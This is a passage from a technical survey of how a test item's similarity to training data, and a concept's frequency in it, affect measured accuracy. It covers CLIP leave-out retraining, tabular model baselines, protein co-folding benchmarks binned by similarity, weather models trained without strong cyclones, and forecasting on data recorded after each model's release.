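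However, the range is only an upper estimate of the effect of similarity. A sketch with no close match on the web may be badly drawn or show its object from an odd angle, which could make it hard for any model. The researchers also computed similarity with another CLIP model's encoder, so the scores may partly reflect which images CLIP models represent well. The experiment described earlier, in which they retrained CLIP without the most similar images, tests the causal effect of similarity more directly.

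### How often a concept appears in training

Nearest-neighbour similarity is the same whether a corpus has one similar image or a million. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted how often each concept appears. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from the class names, captions and prompts of 27 test datasets, and searched for them in five collections of captioned images. They counted an image only if a word search found the concept in its caption and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They required both because captions are often unrelated to their pictures. In 5–36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

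Accuracy grew with the logarithm of frequency, approximately as

accuracy = a + b log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of matching images and a and b are constants for a given model and task. Every tenfold increase in f adds the same b points. If b is 8, going from 100 images to 1,000 adds 8 points, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. The pattern held for ten CLIP models, and for 24 image generators when the researchers scored how attractive the images were.

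Common concepts also tend to have more training images that closely match the test images, which could explain the trend. To rule this out, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a 200-million-image version of LAION and trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP's accuracy fell considerably, but it still did better on common concepts than on rare ones.

Another possible explanation is that common objects are easier to recognise. The researchers found the same trend in models trained on 30 million artificial image–text pairs with a different mix of concepts. This counts against the explanation, as long as the concepts common in the artificial data were not also common on the web. A stronger test would check whether accuracy on each concept rises and falls with its frequency from one collection to another.

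The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to shrink for larger models. Rarity is probably not the only cause of the gap, because telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds is hard even for people, and ImageNet has many easier classes.

An auditor may be able to use concept frequencies from an open corpus as a rough guide to those in a closed one. Concept frequencies in the four collections that the researchers compared had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections were gathered and filtered in different ways.

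Similarity and frequency can also be combined in one score. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *FAMILIARITY*, did this for named entity recognition, in which a model has to find all the words of a given type, such as people or medicines, in a text. Models for this task often train on datasets with thousands of types, and over 80% of the types in the tests may already be among them. The score for a test type is computed as follows:

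1. Measure the cosine similarity between the name of the test type and the name of every training type, and count negative values as 0.
2. Repeat each value once for every training example of that type, sort the list from highest to lowest, and keep the first 1,000 values.
3. Take a weighted average, in which the k-th value has weight 1/k.

With a list of only three values, a test type "person" might have two training examples labelled "human" (similarity 0.9) and one labelled "place" (0.5). Its score is (0.9 + 0.9/2 + 0.5/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.83. With one "human" and two "place" examples, the score would be 0.72.

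Golde and colleagues trained the same kind of model on five datasets and tested each version on seven benchmarks. The version trained on the dataset with the lowest average familiarity (0.56) had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.29, and the version trained on the dataset with the highest (0.90) had an F1 score of 0.59. But the datasets also differed in quality. The two with the lowest scores came from knowledge bases, while language models had labelled at least two of the other three. Among the test types for a single dataset, the correlation between familiarity and F1 was only 0.30–0.52, so familiarity accounted for roughly 9–27% of the variation in F1.

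### Scores that come from the tested model

The two image scores above require a search through training data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, proposed the alignment score, which needs only the pretrained model. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the correct label, measured before fine-tuning. They studied methods that fine-tune CLIP on some domains and test it on another, and found that the alignment score predicted accuracy much better than nearest-neighbour similarity, which predicted it only weakly.

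They applied the score to five datasets from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite, which includes PACS. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, because many contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to climb steeply, and called the upper group "in-pretraining" (DomainBed-IP) and the lower group "out-of-pretraining" (DomainBed-OOP). The table gives average accuracy for four of the models. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP.

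| Model | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 |

Teterwak and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP learned in pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalise. The split is weak evidence for this because it partly selects the images that CLIP already gets wrong. CLIP chooses the label with the highest cosine similarity to the image, so a low similarity to the correct label makes a wrong answer more likely.

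Sorting the images by the model's own output would produce an accuracy gap even if the training data covered every image equally well. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 equally familiar images right, and the alignment score is above the threshold for 90% of the images it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. The upper group then has 630 right answers out of 780, or 81%, and the lower group has 70 out of 220, or 32%, a gap of 49 points.

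CLIPood starts from the same model and stays close to it, so it inherits many of the same errors. Compared with CLIP before fine-tuning, it gained 9.0 points on the poorly aligned images and 5.7 on the well-aligned ones. The difference could mean that fine-tuning helps most where pretraining was weakest, but it could also result from how the images were selected. If a group contains an unusual number of one model's errors, almost any different model will get some of them right.

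The last row of the table shows that the poorly aligned images are also harder in other ways. Even a model fine-tuned on the test domain did 15.2 points worse on them, about half of CLIPood's drop. Some of them probably still have wrong labels, and in most of the datasets the labelled object tends to be smaller when the score is low. The fine-tuned model also started from CLIP, so weak pretraining may explain some of its drop.

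The drops vary widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of household and office objects, accuracy dropped by 27.0 points for CLIPood and 26.6 for the model fine-tuned on the test domain, so the split seems to measure almost only difficulty there. On TerraIncognita, which has pictures from wildlife cameras, the drops were 43.6 and 10.2 points. This is better evidence of a failure to generalise, although CLIPood was already 30 points behind the fine-tuned model on the well-aligned images.

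The alignment score is still useful for finding images on which a fine-tuning method has room to improve, but it does not measure familiarity in the sense used here because it involves no comparison with the corpus. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why an image is well or poorly aligned, though the names "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" suggest one.

An independent score would depend only on the test item and the training data. Researchers would compute it without using the tested model or a close relative, and fix the boundaries of the bins before looking at any results. They would also need a control for difficulty, such as a second model of similar ability that did not train on the data in question. If M is the tested model and C is the control, the estimated effect of familiarity is

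(M's accuracy on familiar items − M's accuracy on unfamiliar items) − (C's accuracy on familiar items − C's accuracy on unfamiliar items).

The earlier comparison of FlexTab with a model trained only on synthetic tables followed this logic. This method is only as reliable as the control, because different items may be hard for a much weaker model.

### Baselines and control models for tables

Tests on tables show how much a simple control can change how we interpret a high score. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examines Tabula-8B on 165 datasets. Tabula-8B is a version of the language model Llama 3 8B, trained further on about 4 million tables. The model reads each row as text and predicts a missing value.

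The first control was a trivial baseline that always gives the most common answer. Tabula-8B was 94.9% accurate on a stroke-prediction dataset, but so was the baseline, because few of the patients had a stroke. Tabula-8B did no better than the baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets. Its median lift, or advantage over the baseline, was 2.5 points on tasks with two possible answers, −0.3 on tasks with several categories, and 32.6 on tasks where the model has to place a number, such as a share price, in one of four ranges.

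The second control was meant to separate knowledge of tables from the ability to follow instructions. Gorla and Puduppully trained the same Llama model on Alpaca, a set of 50,000 general instructions with no tables. The results on the 119 datasets with two or more categories were:

| Model | Accuracy | Average lift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | −9.4 |
| Llama trained on Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 |
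| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 |

The researchers emphasise that the Alpaca model recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. But by that measure Llama without further training recovered 75.0%, even though it did worse than the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. Two other figures are more informative. Instruction training accounted for 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement over Llama, but the Alpaca model had only a quarter of Tabula-8B's lift over the baseline. Training on tables therefore seems to have added something on these tasks, although the researchers traced much of the gap between the two models to a few datasets with overlap.

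For the tasks with four ranges, they gave the Alpaca model 10,000 extra examples from 20 datasets, to teach it the answer format. This closed 71.3% of its gap to Tabula-8B. They then split the other 26 datasets by subject, because stock prices appear in many places on the web:

| Datasets | Tabula-8B's lift | Control's lift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on stocks and finance | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
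| 14 on other subjects | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |

Most of the 60-point difference between Tabula-8B's results on the two groups arises because the financial datasets are much easier. The control's lift was also 41.5 points higher on them. One reason is that the tables often include an adjusted closing price almost identical to the closing price that the model has to predict. Only about 18 points remain for other explanations, including memorised prices. The researchers found Bitcoin records from the test in up to four training tables each, with the answers included.

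The control's 10,000 extra examples were rows of tables, so it tested more than format. It may have learned the shortcut with the adjusted price from those rows. Its results therefore do not show that a model needs only the answer format to match Tabula-8B.

The overlap search found all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment in the training corpus. It found no records from another dataset, where the task is to predict the day of the week of a workout from its date and other details. But a search for one of that dataset's dates together with the correct weekday found 844 matches in unrelated tables. The model could have memorised the answer from those tables, and a search for copied rows would not have detected this.

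Eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B scored highest had some form of overlap with its training data. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the researchers checked for overlap only in datasets on which the model had done well. If eight of the ten lowest-scoring datasets also had overlap, overlap would not explain the high scores. Checking a random sample of datasets from each level of accuracy would show whether overlap and accuracy are related.

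### Protein structures binned by similarity

Structural biology has one of the best examples of a familiarity score that doesn't depend on the models being tested. Co-folding models predict how a protein and a ligand (a small molecule such as a drug) fit together in three dimensions. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Runs N' Poses, built from 2,600 structures that the archive released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models it compares.

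Each test structure's familiarity score measures its similarity to the closest training structure. The score multiplies how much of the binding pocket (the part of the protein that holds the ligand) the two structures share by how closely their ligands match in position, shape and chemical features. It is high only if both measures are high, so a familiar pocket with a ligand in a new position gets a low score. A prediction counted as a success if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position, by a standard average over the ligand's atoms, and scored above 0.8 out of 1 on the ligand's contacts with the protein.

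All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) also reports results for the least similar structures, covering 90 ligands with a similarity below 20 out of 100. AlphaFold3 succeeded on 28.9% of them, ESMFold2 on 27.8%, Protenix on 21.1% and OpenDDE on 15.6%. The sample is so small that the difference between AlphaFold3 and ESMFold2 is one ligand.

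Selecting structures by release date alone did little to exclude familiar ones. Polaris' online version of the benchmark, *Runs N' Poses*, contains 2,073 of the structures, with 76 in the lowest similarity bin and 477 in the highest. About 71% of the structures have a similarity of at least 50, so an overall average mostly reflects familiar cases. Dates can also be ambiguous. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 structures from the benchmark because laboratories had deposited them by the cutoff, although the archive released them later.

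Škrinjar and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend:

- A few heavily studied proteins might dominate the results. The largest group consisted of 171 structures of one coronavirus protein. The trend remained when the researchers kept only one structure from each group of similar ones.
- Unfamiliar structures might have larger ligands or pockets. The models did not favour any size of ligand, and the trend held across pocket sizes.
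- The models might be looking in the wrong place on unfamiliar proteins. In fact, failure to find the right pocket did not seem to be the main problem, even when similarity was low.

The models also did somewhat better on ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data. Many of their successes at low similarity to the training data were on these common ligands. As with image concepts, performance seems to depend on both how similar the closest training example is and how many similar examples there are.

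The choice of similarity score affects how much of a test set looks new. AlphaFold3's developers used thresholds of 40% for protein sequence similarity and 85% for similarity in the ligands' chemical structure. Škrinjar and colleagues found pairs of complexes below those thresholds in which similar ligands sat in nearly the same position in similar pockets. Using several scores makes the results less dependent on any one of them, and *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) uses three on the same benchmark.

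Škrinjar and colleagues came close to an experiment by comparing Boltz-1 with a newer model, Boltz-2, whose training data run to June 2023 and include more than 25,000 additional archive entries. They tested both models on structures released after that date and measured similarity separately for each model's training data. The extra data moved many test structures into higher similarity bins but did not seem to help with those that remained unfamiliar. Because the test structures were the same, comparing the models only on those that changed bins would largely remove the problem of difficulty, although Boltz-2 may differ from Boltz-1 in more than its data.

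Later models have the same weakness. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters reviewed the published results for two of them, PEARL and OF3p. Both did well on several other benchmarks but still struggled on Runs N' Poses with structures unlike their training data.

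## Retraining the model without the domain in question

When researchers split a test by familiarity, one group of items may be harder, so a gap in scores may not be due to familiarity. They can avoid this problem by training one model with the domain in question and another without it, then giving both the same test. Differences in item difficulty then cannot explain a gap between the two models' scores.

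This is a leave-out test, meaning a test on something that researchers deliberately kept out of training, with evidence that they succeeded. For a large corpus, it takes seven steps:

1. Define the domain, with written rules for borderline cases.
2. Label a sample of the corpus by hand and train a classifier on the labels.
3. Set the classifier's threshold so that almost everything it accepts as clean really is clean.
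4. Keep the data that the classifier accepts and remove the rest.
5. Draw a random sample of the same size from the original corpus.
6. Train the same kind of model from scratch on each of the two sets.
7. Test both models on the domain that was left out, and on a domain that was not.

The third step favours precision (the share of accepted items that are clean) over recall (the share of clean items that the classifier accepts). Low recall only wastes data, but low precision leaves items from the domain in the training set. If 1% of 50 million accepted images come from the domain, half a million of them remain. The random sample in the fifth step is necessary because a smaller corpus would lower the score whatever it contained. The second test in the last step shows whether the filter damaged the training data in general.

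### Removing the images closest to the test

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP using a simpler rule that did not require them to define a domain. They took ImageNet as their yardstick, because ImageNet-Sketch is a valid out-of-distribution test for models trained on ImageNet alone. For each test image t, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, s_IN(t), using the nearest-neighbour score from the previous section. They then deleted every LAION image x for which

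cos(u_t, u_x) > s_IN(t).

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60. LAION images with similarities of 0.90 and 0.70 to the sketch are deleted, and one with 0.55 stays. ImageNet's training images were also added to LAION, so that each test sketch was exactly as similar to its nearest training image as it would be for a model trained on ImageNet.

For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule deleted 8.3 million of about 201 million training images, or 4%, and CLIP's accuracy on that test fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it deleted 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Applying the rule to six test sets at once deleted 12.4 million images and lowered accuracy to 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

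These drops are small compared with CLIP's lead over older models. The retrained CLIP scored 68.3% on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. A model trained only on ImageNet with that accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's lead was about 36 points before the deletion and 31 after it, so the closest images account for about 15% of the lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's accuracy, and that the model had learned more general features from a large and varied corpus.

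They did not claim to have removed sketches as a domain. They wrote that this would take a nearly perfect classifier, and that it was unclear where the boundary should be. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph might count as a sketch. They also left open whether CLIP could recognise sketches of dogs by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

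### Removing renditions altogether

A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, an overlapping team, built such a classifier, using texture to separate natural images from renditions. Natural images preserved fine surface detail and included retouched photographs and high-quality computer renders. Renditions had flat or simplified textures, as in most sketches and graphics. Images with elements of both, such as collages, went into an ambiguous class. One person labelled the images, and two others relabelled 3,000 of them as a check. The majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

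At the 98% precision described earlier, the classifier for natural images accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set. LAION was large enough that this still left 57 million images, which make up LAION-Natural. A second classifier, for renditions, produced LAION-Rendition, with 16 million images.

The test sets needed cleaning too. DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles, has a set of paintings, but the team labelled 101 of 1,000 pictures from that set as natural. A model trained on photographs can get such pictures right without generalising to paintings.

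The team then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training set | Natural images (cleaned tests) | Renditions (original tests) | Renditions (cleaned tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.5% | 40.8% |

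Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. It did slightly better on natural images, so the filter did not make the data worse in general. The last row is the best evidence that the missing renditions caused the drop. The training data in that row differ from LAION-Natural only in the 13 million images that the team swapped, and the swap restored all of the lost accuracy.

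To compare results across test sets, the team used the relative corrected OOD accuracy:

(accuracy of CLIP trained on natural images only) / (accuracy of CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size).

A ratio of 1 means that leaving out renditions made no difference. On the cleaned tests, the ratio was about 1 or higher for natural images and about 0.4 for most sets of renditions. It stayed nearly constant as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

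CLIP still scored well above chance on renditions, where guessing would give less than 1% accuracy. It had therefore learned a good deal about drawings from photographs alone. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

### Why the two results are compatible

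Removing the closest images did not remove the domain, so the two experiments do not seem to contradict each other. At least 6.4% of the pruned corpus from 2023, or about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions.

The true share of renditions was probably much higher. At its strict threshold, the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions in the validation set, which suggests that renditions made up roughly 18% of the pruned corpus. The annotator also labelled 4,978 of 19,000 random LAION images (26%) as renditions, compared with the strict classifier's estimate of 7.9%. A share of 26% would also explain why the random sample in the table did about as well as the set with 13 million renditions (23% of 57 million).

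The 2023 experiment shows that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on a close match, as long as it has trained on many other renditions. The 2024 experiment shows that it does much worse without those other renditions.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs plus different parts of DomainNet, keeping the training sets similar in size. They tested every model on the same sketches of certain objects, with a list of possible answers that also included other objects.

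| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of possible answers that never appear in the test | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the objects in the test | 44.3% |

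Training on sketches of unrelated objects, together with the other styles, closed 70% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. This training set most resembles the pruned corpus from 2023, which lacked the sketches closest to the test images but kept many others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that accuracy held up in the 2023 experiment because CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object, though they say other factors need to be ruled out.

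The models that scored 28.1% had trained on some sketches, yet they did slightly worse than models that had trained on none. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models trained on some sketches had learned a shortcut, which was to classify any sketch as one of the objects sketched in their training data. The higher score with sketches of unrelated objects supports this explanation. Researchers should therefore not assume that removing part of a domain will give a score between those for removing all of it and removing none.

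How much carries over also depends on the domain. CLIP, trained on all the other styles, recognised 50.7% of very simple doodles when its training data also included doodles of the same objects, but only 1.7% when it did not. The ratio of 0.4 for renditions may therefore be a poor guide to other domains.

### Limits of the CLIP experiments

The largest clean training set had 57 million images, a seventh of the 400 million that OpenAI used for CLIP. The ratio stayed stable over a 14-fold increase in data, so a sudden change at larger scale is unlikely. But all the team's CLIP models had the same architecture and size, and a larger model might learn more about drawings from the same photographs.

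The two follow-ups from 2025 do not settle this. Kempf and colleagues used smaller base sets, of 0.5 to 10 million images, because they lacked the computing power for more. But their results were consistent across three base datasets and several types of image encoder. The other follow-up, described below, did no retraining.

Drawing the boundary by texture is reasonable because image classifiers tend to rely on texture, but the team could instead have separated photographs from all other images. Realistic computer renders would then have been in the left-out domain. CLIP would probably have classified them more accurately than sketches, which would have raised the ratio. The figure of 0.4 is specific to the team's definition of a rendition and to its test sets.

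The strict thresholds also left 63.7% of LAION in the ambiguous group, which the team excluded from both clean sets. Many were probably ordinary photographs that the classifiers couldn't label with enough confidence. Others combined photographs and drawings, and may help a model connect the two. The set with 13 million swapped images had no ambiguous group either, so CLIP doesn't need these images if it has clear renditions. Training a model on only natural and ambiguous images would show how far the ambiguous ones can substitute for clear renditions.

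Removing a picture also removes its caption, so a model trained on LAION-Natural had fewer chances to learn what phrases such as "a sketch of" refer to. Some of its lost accuracy may come from the missing captions. But the classifier was not perfect, so LAION-Natural must still contain some renditions, and a perfectly clean set would presumably have lowered the score further.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

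Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and researchers test them on later years of the same archive. A good forecast of a severe storm may therefore depend on the model having seen similar storms in training. The archive may not contain the strongest possible storms.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, after removing strong cyclones from the training data, which covered 1979 to 2015. This made strong cyclones artificial "gray swans", events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

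They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 to Category 5. Sun's team trained five models on each of five datasets, starting from different random weights:

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
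| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good |
| All data with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa (25%) | Far too weak, with pressures barely below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for the Western Pacific | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
| The same, but only for the North Atlantic | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

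The random removal controlled for dataset size. It also matched the mix of seasons in the data without strong cyclones, because removing cyclones removes data mostly from the cyclone season. The models trained after random removal did about as well as those trained on all the data, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain why the models trained without strong cyclones failed.

Hurricane Lee, from 2023, shows how the models trained without strong cyclones failed. Each of the five models made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, 255 in total. Almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 when the training data included strong cyclones. Without those cyclones in the training data, every forecast had the storm weakening at first and stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Across the 20 storms, these models also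 predicted weakening when they started from a cyclone that was already stronger than any in their training data.

The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others. Strong cyclones are such a small part of the world's weather that even complete failure on them hardly changes an average.

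The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where winter storms can be just as deep, but these did not help. Winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so the relationship between pressure and wind is different. A familiarity score based on pressure alone would have misleadingly rated the Category 5 cyclones as familiar.

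Training on strong cyclones in other oceans helped. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on all the data. The Pacific result is more informative than the North Atlantic one, because the Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the data removed in the global version and the North Atlantic for only about 9%. The models tested on the North Atlantic were therefore still trained on most of the strong cyclones.

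A model can apply what it learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to strong cyclones in another, much as CLIP can apply what it learned from sketches of some objects to sketches of others. Both models did much worse when researchers removed the whole category, strong cyclones or sketches, from the training data.

The experiment leaves a wide gap between the strongest training storms, at 988 hPa, and the test storms, at below 970 hPa. It therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on Category 4 cyclones could forecast a Category 5. Sun and colleagues also tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, though they expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way.

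Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three of them on 178 cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than they had worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models do. However, neither study withheld strong cyclones from training, so the results show how models perform when the training data covers such storms well, but not how they would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

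### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

The cyclone experiment took 25 training runs, each about seven days long on four A100 graphics processors. The total was about 700 processor-days, even though the model's users consider its training compute low. Each CLIP model in the 2023 and 2024 studies took several days on four or eight A100s, and Kempf's smaller models took about 25,000 hours in total on older processors. Defining the domain takes much less time. At the annotator's rate of 750 to 1,000 images per hour, labelling 19,000 images takes 19 to 25 hours.

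One way to save computing power is to fine-tune an existing model on altered data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) to explain a surprisingly good forecast. In April 2024, an average of about 60 mm of rain fell over the area around Dubai in 12 hours. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

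The researchers suspected that GraphCast had learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere. They took ten years of training data, capped the rainfall in those storms at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai data unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, but it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

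This is good evidence that the forecast depended on examples from other regions, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate from lighter rain. Capping the rainfall hides the heavy rain and also trains the model to predict 30 mm in conditions that produced much more, so even a model that could extrapolate would learn to stop at the cap. Deleting the storms would avoid this, but a fine-tuned model would still retain what it learned from them in its original training, which is why the cyclone study had to start from random weights.

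Unlearning tries to remove that memory. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, considered retraining CLIP without a domain too expensive, and trained it to forget DomainNet instead. During fine-tuning, they rewarded CLIP for giving DomainNet images internal representations that a classifier could not tell from those of random noise. At the same time, they trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The table compares the result with fine-tuning on the captioned images alone:

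| Test set | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

CLIP got much worse at DomainNet's sketches but lost less than a point on ImageNet-Sketch relative to ordinary fine-tuning. If it had forgotten sketches as a domain, both scores should have fallen sharply, as the scores for renditions did in the retraining experiment. CLIP also got worse at photographs. The procedure seems to have suppressed features particular to DomainNet, along with some general ability. Son and colleagues call it an approximation, and it is too incomplete to show how CLIP would do on a domain it had never trained on.

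### When a small model can stand in for a large one

The remaining option is to retrain a smaller model of the same kind, or to use less data, and assume that the large model would respond to the domain's removal in the same way. Outsiders have no other choice if the corpus is closed, because only the developer can remove data from it. A small proxy may be good enough in some cases but not in others.

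The effect should be stable across several dataset and model sizes. CLIP's ratio is stable across amounts of data, but this has not yet been shown across model sizes. The effect of exact copies in language models is not stable, since in Bordt's experiments copies helped larger models more and their effect faded with further training. Results from a proxy trained at one size could therefore be badly wrong for a larger model.

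The proxy model must also be good enough at the task for a drop in its score to be measurable. If a small model trained on the relevant data still solves almost no mathematics problems, removing that data cannot lower its score by much, even if it would greatly lower a large model's score.

Finally, the proxy's corpus has to resemble the large model's. The version of OpenAI's CLIP that the 2023 study used for comparison scored 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. Multiplying that by the ratio of 0.4 suggests that it would have scored about 17% without renditions in its training data. This estimate assumes that OpenAI's closed corpus had enough renditions to help CLIP about as much as LAION's did. If it had fewer, they would have contributed less to CLIP's score, and 17% would be too low.

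## Testing on data recorded after the model was released

Outsiders usually can't retrain a large model, but they can test it on data that did not exist when its developers trained it. A temporal hold-out consists only of observations recorded after the release of every model in the comparison. It works even if the training corpora are not public, because observations recorded after a model's release can't have been in its corpus. It also prevents leakage through correlated series, because the corpus can't contain other series from the test period either.

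Forecasting is well suited to this method because public institutions publish new figures every day. The procedure is:

1. Fix the forecast origin, the moment at which the forecasts begin, after the release of the newest model.
2. Choose the series by a rule before seeing any results, such as every currency for which a central bank publishes a rate.
3. Give every model the same context, meaning the same stretch of past values up to the origin.
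4. Run simple methods on the same series, including a naive forecast that only repeats past values.
5. Release the code that fetches the data, so that others can rebuild the test or move its origin forward.

The last step matters because a published test set, such as the TIME collection described earlier, can end up in the next model's training data. *fev-bench* (2025), which introduces another forecasting benchmark, points out that users then have to rely on developers to report this. With the code, researchers can instead collect newer data for each new model.

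### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used this procedure with a forecast origin of 1 January 2026. They compared six pretrained models (two versions of TimesFM, three of Chronos, and Moirai 2.0) with four classical statistical methods and three machine-learning models trained on each test dataset's past values. The forecasts covered 48 hours for hourly series, 14 steps for daily ones, 13 weeks for weekly ones and 8 months for monthly ones. For the hourly series, every method received at most the last 2,016 values (twelve weeks).

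They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = (average absolute error of the forecast) / (average absolute error of a seasonal naive forecast on the past data).

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. Dividing by its error puts series with different units on one scale. The table gives the lowest average MASE in each category:

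| Group | Series | Pretrained | Classical | Trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.073 | 1.499 | 1.202 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.043 | 1.191 | 1.093 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 0.895 | 1.024 | 0.903 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.155 | 1.045 | 1.227 |
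| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.390 | 2.405 | 2.539 |

Pretrained models were ahead on five of the seven groups. Their largest gain over the classical methods was on weekly Wikipedia views, where their error was 28% lower (1.073 compared with 1.499).

On electricity, the classical method Theta ranked first, though the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, there was no significant difference between any of the thirteen methods, including the naive forecast. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had included exchange rates as a check on the test. Forecasters have long found that nothing reliably beats a naive forecast of exchange rates, so a significant winner would have cast doubt on the test.

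The gains are smaller when the comparison includes models trained on each dataset. On weekly Wikipedia views, the gain shrinks from 28% to 11%, because a small neural network trained on those series had an error of 1.202. On air quality, it shrinks from 13% to under 1%, too little for a rank test to distinguish the best pretrained model from N-BEATS, a network trained on the air-quality data. Pretraining still saves the user the work of training a model.

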